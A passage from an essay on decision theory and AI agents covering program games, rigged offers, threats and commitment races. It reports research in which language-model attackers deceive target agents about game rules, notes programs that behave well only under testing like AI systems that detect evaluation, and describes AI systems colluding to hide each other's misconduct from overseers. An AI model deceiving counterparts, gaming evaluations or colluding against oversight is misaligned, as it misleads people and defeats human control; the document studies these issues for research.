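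Then Kimi K2, an earlier relative of the model trained against its own copies, wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Between stages, each player saw its opponent's last program and could rewrite its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some players only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can collect coins at each other's expense.

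Every type of player generally scored best against the cooperative type. The other types exploited the cooperative players only moderately, and the deceptive players did not substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate which types would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players and a population of deceptive players were both stable. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers replaced all the other types.

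The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. The players had learned to adapt between stages instead, and 90.1% of their later programs showed a reaction to the opponent's previous program. So this experiment is partly about reputation, which can sustain cooperation without code reading.

Glass used a game without repeated play, in which a dictator holds 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English, and the dictator's document can make the choice depend on the recipient's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the dictator's. Because extra units are worth less to someone who already has many, the dictator loses about a fifth as much from sharing as the recipient gains. Nine strategies played one another and themselves in both roles. The table shows five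 of them.

| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Shares with, out of 9 | Receives a share from, out of 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except unconditional ones | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
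| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Among these programs, the selfish strategy does worst because only Generous shares with it. Generous comes second from last because four of the nine strategies take from it. The programs reward conditional cooperation but often exploit unconditional cooperation, as PrudentBot does.

The coalition and Chivalry both share with Mirror and take from Selfish, but they also take from each other. The coalition punishes Generous for subsidising the selfish, and Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous. When Glass let successful strategies spread under strong selection, about 80% of random starting populations ended with the coalition's norm, and Generous died out. The rest ended with Chivalry's norm, and Generous survived.

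Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with at least 78 of Claude's 81 decisions. The ranking depends more on which strategies Glass included than on which model judges. He notes that for any strategy, someone could write another that recognises it and singles it out, so no strategy is best against all possible opponents. The judge's leanings also affect the ranking. When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and taking both fit the rule, and the model chose sharing.

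Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about the other. They used eight fixed programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator loses 1 and the other player gains 3. When the programs had full access to each other's code, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

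When programs had only partial access to each other's code, cooperation appeared suddenly as access increased. In one case, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing a program that they would cooperate with if they could see it fully. They all defected when the available signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and all cooperated at 48%. The threshold was 14% for programs that required only 50% confidence, while programs that required certainty needed full access. These figures depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced cooperation, but there was no single clear threshold.

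Duclaux and colleagues study this because cooperation can harm outsiders. If two AI systems are supposed to report each other's misconduct to a human overseer, mutual cooperation means both stay silent.

### Code that may not be the code that runs

All these games assume that the program each player shows is the one that plays. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the equilibria in which neither player randomizes have exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. Cooperative code is then as easy to fake as the hidden preferences in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model.

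Partial checks can be enough to keep players honest. A player who publishes a cooperative program but runs a defecting one earns 2 if nobody notices and 0 if the other side notices and defects. An honest player earns 1, so honesty earns more on average only if the checks catch more than half of the fakes.

Testing a program's behaviour is a weaker check than reading its code. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program can behave well on test inputs and differently on all other inputs, so tests deter cheating only if the program cannot tell them from real encounters. They compare such programs with AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them. Simulate-and-stop programs have the same weakness, because an opponent that could detect a simulation would cooperate inside it and defect outside.

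Modern AI systems add a further difficulty, because most of their behaviour comes from neural network weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes these weights as millions of opaque numbers that mean nothing to another agent and can differ between networks that behave alike. The paper proposes that agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which a language model can interpret. It tests this on tasks in which the players gain by coordinating, so the results are little evidence of what happens when an agent could gain by exploiting the one whose code it reads. An agent that publishes readable code also still has unreadable weights, which determine whether it follows that code.

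Unreadable weights make it much harder to prove how a model will behave, but they hinder simulation far less. Anyone with a copy of a model can run it as often as they like, and will often predict it better than any driver could predict a hitchhiker. Copying and inspection should therefore make accurate predictors more common, both those looking for agents to cooperate with and those looking for agents to exploit.

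Doubts about a program's code can drive off readers who would reward cooperation without deterring those who would exploit it. Suppose a reader thinks a program will cooperate with probability *v*. A reader who cooperates in return expects 2*v* − 1, which is worse than walking away if *v* is below one half. A reader who defects against a program that cooperates unconditionally expects 2*v*, which is never worse than walking away. Only a program that can also read the exploiter's code, and refuse it, stops exploiters from gaining.

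## Environments built against a known decision procedure

An opponent needs a program's code to exploit it, but decision theories are published, so anyone can work out what one recommends in some situation and then arrange that situation so that the recommendation turns out badly. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to do this to any decision theory.

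An agent can take only one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The person who set up the game put $2,000 in the opaque box unless a particular theory, X, permits taking it, in which case she left it empty. The agent knows all this. Skalse assumes that X always permits at least one choice, which leaves three possibilities.

| What X permits | Opaque box | A follower of X gets | A rival can get |
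|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 every time |

The last row covers theories that recommend randomising. If X prescribes a coin toss, it permits the opaque box, so that box is empty and X's followers average $500. If X permits both boxes, a follower who takes the transparent one does as well as anyone, but X did not require that choice. A defender could add a clause to X requiring the transparent box in this game. The amended theory then permits only the transparent box, so a new game built against it has $2,000 in the opaque one.

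The recipe also works against theories such as UDT, whose advice depends on the agent's prior. The maker of the game fills the opaque box unless the theory permits agents *with this prior* to take it. A more sensible prior therefore doesn't protect an updateless agent from someone who knows that prior.

The maker of Skalse's game only has to work out what the decision procedure X recommends, which must be possible if anybody can follow X. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, she doesn't have to predict what a particular player will do, and she doesn't need to know who will play or which theory they hold. Her payments depend only on which box the player takes, so a player who has never heard of X faces the same boxes as someone who follows it. Causal theorists object that Newcomb's predictor offers one-boxers better options, but that objection doesn't apply to this game.

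An FDT agent who is the target reasons that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended it, so the agent takes the transparent one and leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent who knows which theory she follows does the same. A CDT agent cannot settle on a box. If he concludes that CDT permits only the transparent box, he can infer that the opaque one holds $2,000, and CDT then tells him to take it. If he concludes that CDT permits the opaque box, he can infer that it is empty.

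### What each reply costs

One of the three defenses of X that Skalse considers is to call the game unfair, but that requires a principle that excludes the game. The game is winnable, because a better choice is available, and it does not reward or punish agents for the theory they hold. It also meets Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that the outcome should depend only on what the agent does.

One could instead deny that X's follower and her rival face the same problem. Their boxes are the same and they see the same things, but someone who knows that she follows X can infer something about the opaque box that her rival cannot infer from his own choice. If a fair comparison requires equal beliefs, Skalse's comparison fails, but so do many comparisons in Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer and a two-boxer who each know their own theory can predict their own choices and so reach different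 beliefs about what is in box B. One-boxers who use this defence can therefore no longer argue from the fact that they usually leave richer.

The remaining defence is that X gives the right advice even though its rival earns more, just as buying a lottery ticket can be foolish even if the ticket wins. Skalse replies that the ticket buyer lacks information, whereas the agent in this game knows enough to deduce what the box contains. One could still argue that X should recommend the transparent box, because its followers then get $1,000 and would get nothing if it recommended the other box. But someone who follows the rival theory and takes the $2,000 is not making a mistake either, so the rational choice would depend on which theory a person already follows. Skalse does not see how to make sense of that, and suspects that this defence amounts to saying that followers of the two theories face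 different problems.

This last defence is more useful to an engineer choosing a theory to build into a machine than to a philosopher. If the maker of the game will target whatever theory the engineer installs, $1,000 is the most any machine can get, and a theory that recommends the transparent box gets it. If the maker has already chosen a target, the engineer should install a different theory. Which case holds depends on what the makers of such games know and want.

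### Simulated followers and a rock that demands $9

The 2012 forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT* had already described two games of this kind, both targeting timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. In one, Omega presents the usual two boxes and truthfully announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put $1 million in box B if the simulated agent took one box and nothing if it took both.

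A TDT agent treats its own choice and the simulated agent's as the same choice, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Other agents can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so they can take both and get $1,001,000. If box A held almost $1 million instead of $1,000, they would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

The post's other game has ten boxes, one of which holds $1 million. Omega has put the money in the box that a simulated TDT agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest number in a tie. A TDT agent does best by picking each box with equal probability. That produces a tie, so the money goes into box 1, and the agent finds it one time in ten. Any other agent can follow this reasoning and take box 1. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent would win one time in a thousand.

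Commenters suggested that a TDT program could do better by distinguishing itself from the program Omega simulated. Suppose Alice and Bob are TDT programs that differ only in a comment in their code, and Omega simulated Alice. Alice has to take one box, but Bob can see that he wasn't the one simulated, so he can take both. The post's author worried that programs that distinguish themselves over such small differences would fail to cooperate with each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as CliqueBots do when their code differs. A commenter replied that Alice and Bob are in symmetrical positions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since each faces a near-copy of itself, but not in Omega's game, where the simulated Alice faces a problem based on her own code and Bob faces one based on Alice's. This reply may work, but Omega could simulate Bob in another game, and then Bob would have to take one box.

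Another commenter described a game that doesn't single out any agent. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes only one box. The CDT agent takes both boxes and averages $501,000, while the TDT agent takes one and averages $500,000. Each would get $1,000 if both agents took two boxes, and $1,000,000 if both took one. The CDT agent therefore loses $499,000 by taking both boxes, and is ahead only because the TDT agent takes one. So an agent can make the best available choice and still earn less than one that makes a worse choice.

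The same thing can happen when the environment contains another player instead of Omega. Two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose one player is an FDT agent and the other is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The agent can't influence the rock, so it asks for $1 and the rock gets $9. A second FDT agent in the rock's place would do worse, getting at most $5 on average, because neither agent would have an advantage over the other.

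The FDT agent gives way to the rock because nobody put the rock there to exploit it, so nobody can easily profit from this behavior. If an engineer noticed the rock's success and built a robot that always demands $9, the agent would refuse for the same reason it refuses blackmail, and the robot would get nothing. Two such robots would also get nothing from each other.

If the agent can't tell a rock from a robot, it can defend itself the way a program does against lopsided offers, by accepting only some of the time. Accepting 55% of the time makes the $9 demand worth $4.95 on average, just under the $5 from an even split, and costs the agent an average of 45 cents whenever it meets a real rock.

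### A seller who profits from CDT

In Skalse's game and Omega's games, somebody gives money away, but *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a game, the Adversarial Offer, that makes money for the person who sets it up. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

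A CDT buyer reasons that the contents are already settled. Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box is full, and both are if she predicted that he would buy nothing. His probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so he must think at least one of them is at least 50% likely to be full. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he buys it. But the seller has usually foreseen which box he would buy and left it empty. He loses

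$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

on average, and the seller gains it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with her that the box is probably empty and wishes he had chosen the other one. EDT and FDT agents buy nothing and lose nothing.

The seller can still profit if her predictions are right only 51% of the time, by putting $2.02 instead of $3 in each box she fills. A box that the buyer thinks is half likely to be full still looks worth $1.01 to him, but she pays out only 0.49 × $2.02, or about $0.99, on average. People are at least this predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

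They also describe a version in which the buyer loses money for certain. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer who cannot commit in advance knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20, although he could refuse both offers for nothing. If he could follow a policy chosen on Monday, he would avoid paying, but he would still lose money on average in the original game, which has only one decision.

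Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that causal theorists can't dismiss the Adversarial Offer as a case their theory was never meant for, because it closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to distinguish CDT from its rivals. A more promising response is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each box. If he considers several probability estimates and judges each purchase by the worst of them, he will decline both boxes in the Adversarial Offer but still take both in Newcomb's problem.

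EDT has a corresponding weakness, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls Evidential Blackmail. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty has read its source code and sends it a letter demanding $1 million. She says she sent the letter only because either there is a scandal or the AI will pay, but not both. Paying would then be proof that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent one. Such an agent gets the letter 99.6% of the time and pays her $996,000 on average. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only when there is a scandal, and pays her nothing.

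### Who has a reason to build them

Oesterheld and Conitzer contrast their game, the Adversarial Offer, with Skalse's. In the Adversarial Offer, the victim gives money to another agent when he could have walked away, so that agent has a reason to set up the game. The table shows which of the environments described so far give another agent such a reason.

| Environment | Target | What its maker pays or earns |
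|---|---|---|
| Skalse's boxes | Any chosen theory | Pays $1,000 or $2,000 to anyone who chooses well |
| Omega's simulated TDT agent | TDT | Pays $1,000,000 to followers and $1,001,000 to others |
| Inverse Newcomb predictor | One-boxers | Pays $1,001,000 to each two-boxer |
| Adversarial Offer | CDT | Earns $0.25 a sale |
| Evidential Blackmail | EDT | Earns the sum demanded, 99.6% of the time |
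| False Omega who always reports tails | UDT agents who pay | Earns $100 a visit |

The makers in the top three rows lose money, just as a driver would if she rescued only people she expected to cheat her. The makers in the bottom three rows can use their earnings to look for more victims. An agent should therefore give profitable traps much more weight than punitive ones when considering which to expect. Profitable traps don't single out cooperative agents, either. The agent that loses to the seller follows CDT, the theory that recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

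Some people have a reason to build traps for agents. A company might accept a loss to ruin a competitor's agent. Safety researchers might set traps to find out how a system fails, or to keep control of it. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, proposes that even a superintelligent system could have a weakness in its decision theory that rarely matters in ordinary use but causes obvious blunders when someone exploits it. In one of his examples, a predictor who never errs puts a $1 loss in the box she expects a CDT agent to choose and $3 in the other. The agent keeps playing and loses $1 every round. Casper thinks designers could deliberately give a system such flaws, and that some of them might help contain it. These traps would be aimed at particular systems, so they are weak evidence about what most agents will meet.

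Someone building a trap for an agent also needs to know how that agent makes decisions. They could begin by asking it, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both name FDT as their favourite decision theory, but the name isn't enough, because a game like Skalse's depends on exactly what the theory permits. The commenters on the 2012 post could not agree on what a TDT agent would do if its code contained an extra comment. The label "CDT" is no more precise, since Weatherson counts four families of causal theory that give different verdicts on a single type of problem with two options and an accurate predictor. It is easier for an adversary who wants to profit to try things on the agent and see what makes money.

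### Experiments on agents with fixed policies

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested this method on language models in *Profit is the Red Team*. They kept a target model's instructions fixed and searched for a prompt that would make an opposing model as profitable as possible against it. The search generated variations on a prompt, played each against the target, kept those with the highest average profit and repeated the process. It used only the profit, with no information about the target's decision theory or known kinds of attack.

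In one game, the players had to agree on how to split 100 units, and each had a cost of 30. An agreement therefore left 40 units of profit to share, and either player could walk away without gaining or losing anything. Before the search, the attackers made between 20 and 22 units on average, about half the profit. Afterwards they averaged between 39 and 65, depending on which of six models they faced. If an attacker made more than 40, the target had accepted a deal that was worse for it than walking away. The average was above 40 against every model except GPT-5.2, where it was 39.

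The attackers mostly lied about the rules. One told its target that a player's profit was the total minus the player's share, so a small share was the better deal. In an auction, another posed as an official and announced that the system would treat any bid above 3 as zero. These tricks work on a target that tends to believe what others tell it and to help them finish the task, and they have little to do with decision theory.

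An agent can learn to exploit opponents it never trained against. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer that trained against a seller with a fixed policy. The buyer learned to open with aggressive offers and took most of the gains from trade, and it continued to do well against stronger sellers it had not met in training.

Agreeableness is a likely source of these losses. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with bargaining agents built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The two groups earned similar amounts overall, but people insisted on fair exchanges, while the agents tended to make concessions to get their offers accepted. The paper warns that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation. Wang and colleagues' attackers found the same agreeableness in newer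 models.

A fixed policy that cooperates with rivals can also be vulnerable. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) models shops that let language models set their prices. A shop chooses its model's policy by writing the prompt, and the policy stays the same even if a competitor abandons the high prices that both had been charging. An agent with such a policy is a CooperateBot towards defectors. The paper also suggests that more capable models may notice these defections and respond, which would make them closer to conditional cooperators.

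### Refusing threats

Threats are the most familiar way to profit from knowing how someone will respond, though carrying one out usually leaves the threatener worse off. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its owner gives up a market. Suppose the market is worth $1,000 to the threatener and she always carries out her threat when an owner refuses. If a fraction *g* of owners give in, she makes an average of $1,000 × *g* − $100 × (1 − *g*) per threat, which is positive when more than one owner in eleven gives in.

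If she knows that a particular owner will refuse, threatening him only costs her $100, so a policy of refusing is a good defence when other people can see it. It is less useful to an owner whom she can't tell apart from the rest, because she will threaten him as long as one in eleven of the others gives in. Each person who refuses makes threats slightly less profitable, which benefits everyone, but those who refuse without anyone knowing in advance have to endure the advertisements.

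Language models did not reliably behave like this in Oesterheld and colleagues' preliminary tests. Some never gave in to threats, while others gave in even to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The experimenters suspect that the models had seen few pointless threats in training, since people seldom threaten to do something unless they believe the other side wants to prevent it. The experimenters had to adjust their instructions before running the main experiments, which used models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

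*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) also describes a strategic danger in committing to refuse. Agents who care only about consequences make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. When two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the driver who first throws out the steering wheel wins. Each side therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment, and may do so before it has thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each resolved to punish bullies severely but define a fair bargain differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

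In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that AIs might fight over threats even if people rarely do. He says that an AI can bind itself by changing its code, that its promises may be easier to believe, and that its victims may find it harder to retaliate. People can seldom make a lifelong commitment on a whim, and he is glad that he could not when he first learned about updatelessness.

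DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a simpler example. Two AIs can each create a successor that is bound to demand 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. Accepting a 60% demand slightly less than five times in six would be an easy defence here, but AIs that have locked in their demands can no longer use it.

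*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped the proposal would stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

Oesterheld and colleagues study a defence against threats that does not require anyone to move first. The owner gives his agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra aim that he doesn't share. In their experiments, the agent cares as much about preventing the threatener from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing her from spending it on hostile advertisements. Threatening to burn the money is then as likely to get her what she wants as threatening to run the advertisements. If the agent refuses and she burns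 the money, the owner loses nothing. She has no reason to object to the surrogate goal, because it does not weaken her position, whereas a commitment to refuse would.

The defence depends on the threatener knowing and believing the agent's policy. The agent must also react to a threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat, or the threatener will prefer the ordinary kind. Experimenters tested whether models could do this in 101 scenarios. Telling a model to adopt the goal worked much less well than fine-tuning it or using three separate prompts. The first prompt asked whether a message contained a threat to burn money, the second translated that threat into an ordinary one, and the third asked the model to respond to the translation. Fine-tuning and the three prompts matched the reactions about equally well, but the three prompts changed the model's behaviour elsewhere the least.

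DiGiovanni describes another measure of this type, in which two sides agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. He warns that an AI or its developers could rule out such arrangements too early, for example by forbidding every change of goals that a human has not approved. He also expects that advanced AIs might make their commitments depend on the decision theory behind another AI's commitments. The theory would then be part of the bargaining, and an agent might have to consider how others see its reasons as well as its actions.

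### Secrecy, randomness and learning from losses

An agent could hide its policy, which would make threats and rigged offers less reliable for those who set them up and would defeat a trap that depends on the agent's prior. But a driver who can't tell whether a traveller will pay has no reason to rescue him, and programs that cooperate only on proof that the other program will cooperate would defect against one they couldn't read. Secrecy also does not stop an exploiter who can experiment, as Wang and colleagues' attackers did. A more attractive approach is for the agent to show that it keeps its promises and refuses threats, but hide the lowest price it would accept, because an exploiter can use that price and a cooperative partner does not need it.

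Randomness can protect an agent from predictors, but not from a trap that depends on the agent's decision theory. In the Adversarial Offer, a CDT buyer who tossed a coin that the seller couldn't predict would find $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. In Skalse's game, tossing a coin costs $500. Even in the Adversarial Offer, a CDT buyer may not toss the coin. Under CDT, a coin toss is never better than both of the boxes it chooses between, so one extra cent in one of the boxes may be enough to stop him from using it. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin, in which case a CDT buyer wouldn't toss it.

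Wang and colleagues collected the games that had gone worst for each target model and asked that model to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, which they added to its instructions. In the splitting game, the models had been losing between 2.4 and 25 units on average. With the rules, all six made a profit of between 1.6 and 9.3 units against the same attackers. The rules mainly helped the models avoid bad deals, since even the highest profit was less than half of the 20 units that an even split would have given them.

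This kind of learning would not be enough for an orthodox CDT agent facing the Adversarial Offer. More losses would only confirm that the seller is right about 75% of the time, which the agent already believed when it bought its first box. It would have to change how it chooses, not just what it believes. Wang and colleagues' rules change how a model chooses, and preliminary tests suggest they usually hold up when attackers adapt to them. In a minority of cases, the models needed further rounds of attack and correction. An exploiter can still profit if it meets the agent only once, or if it meets many copies of the agent before any of them learns.
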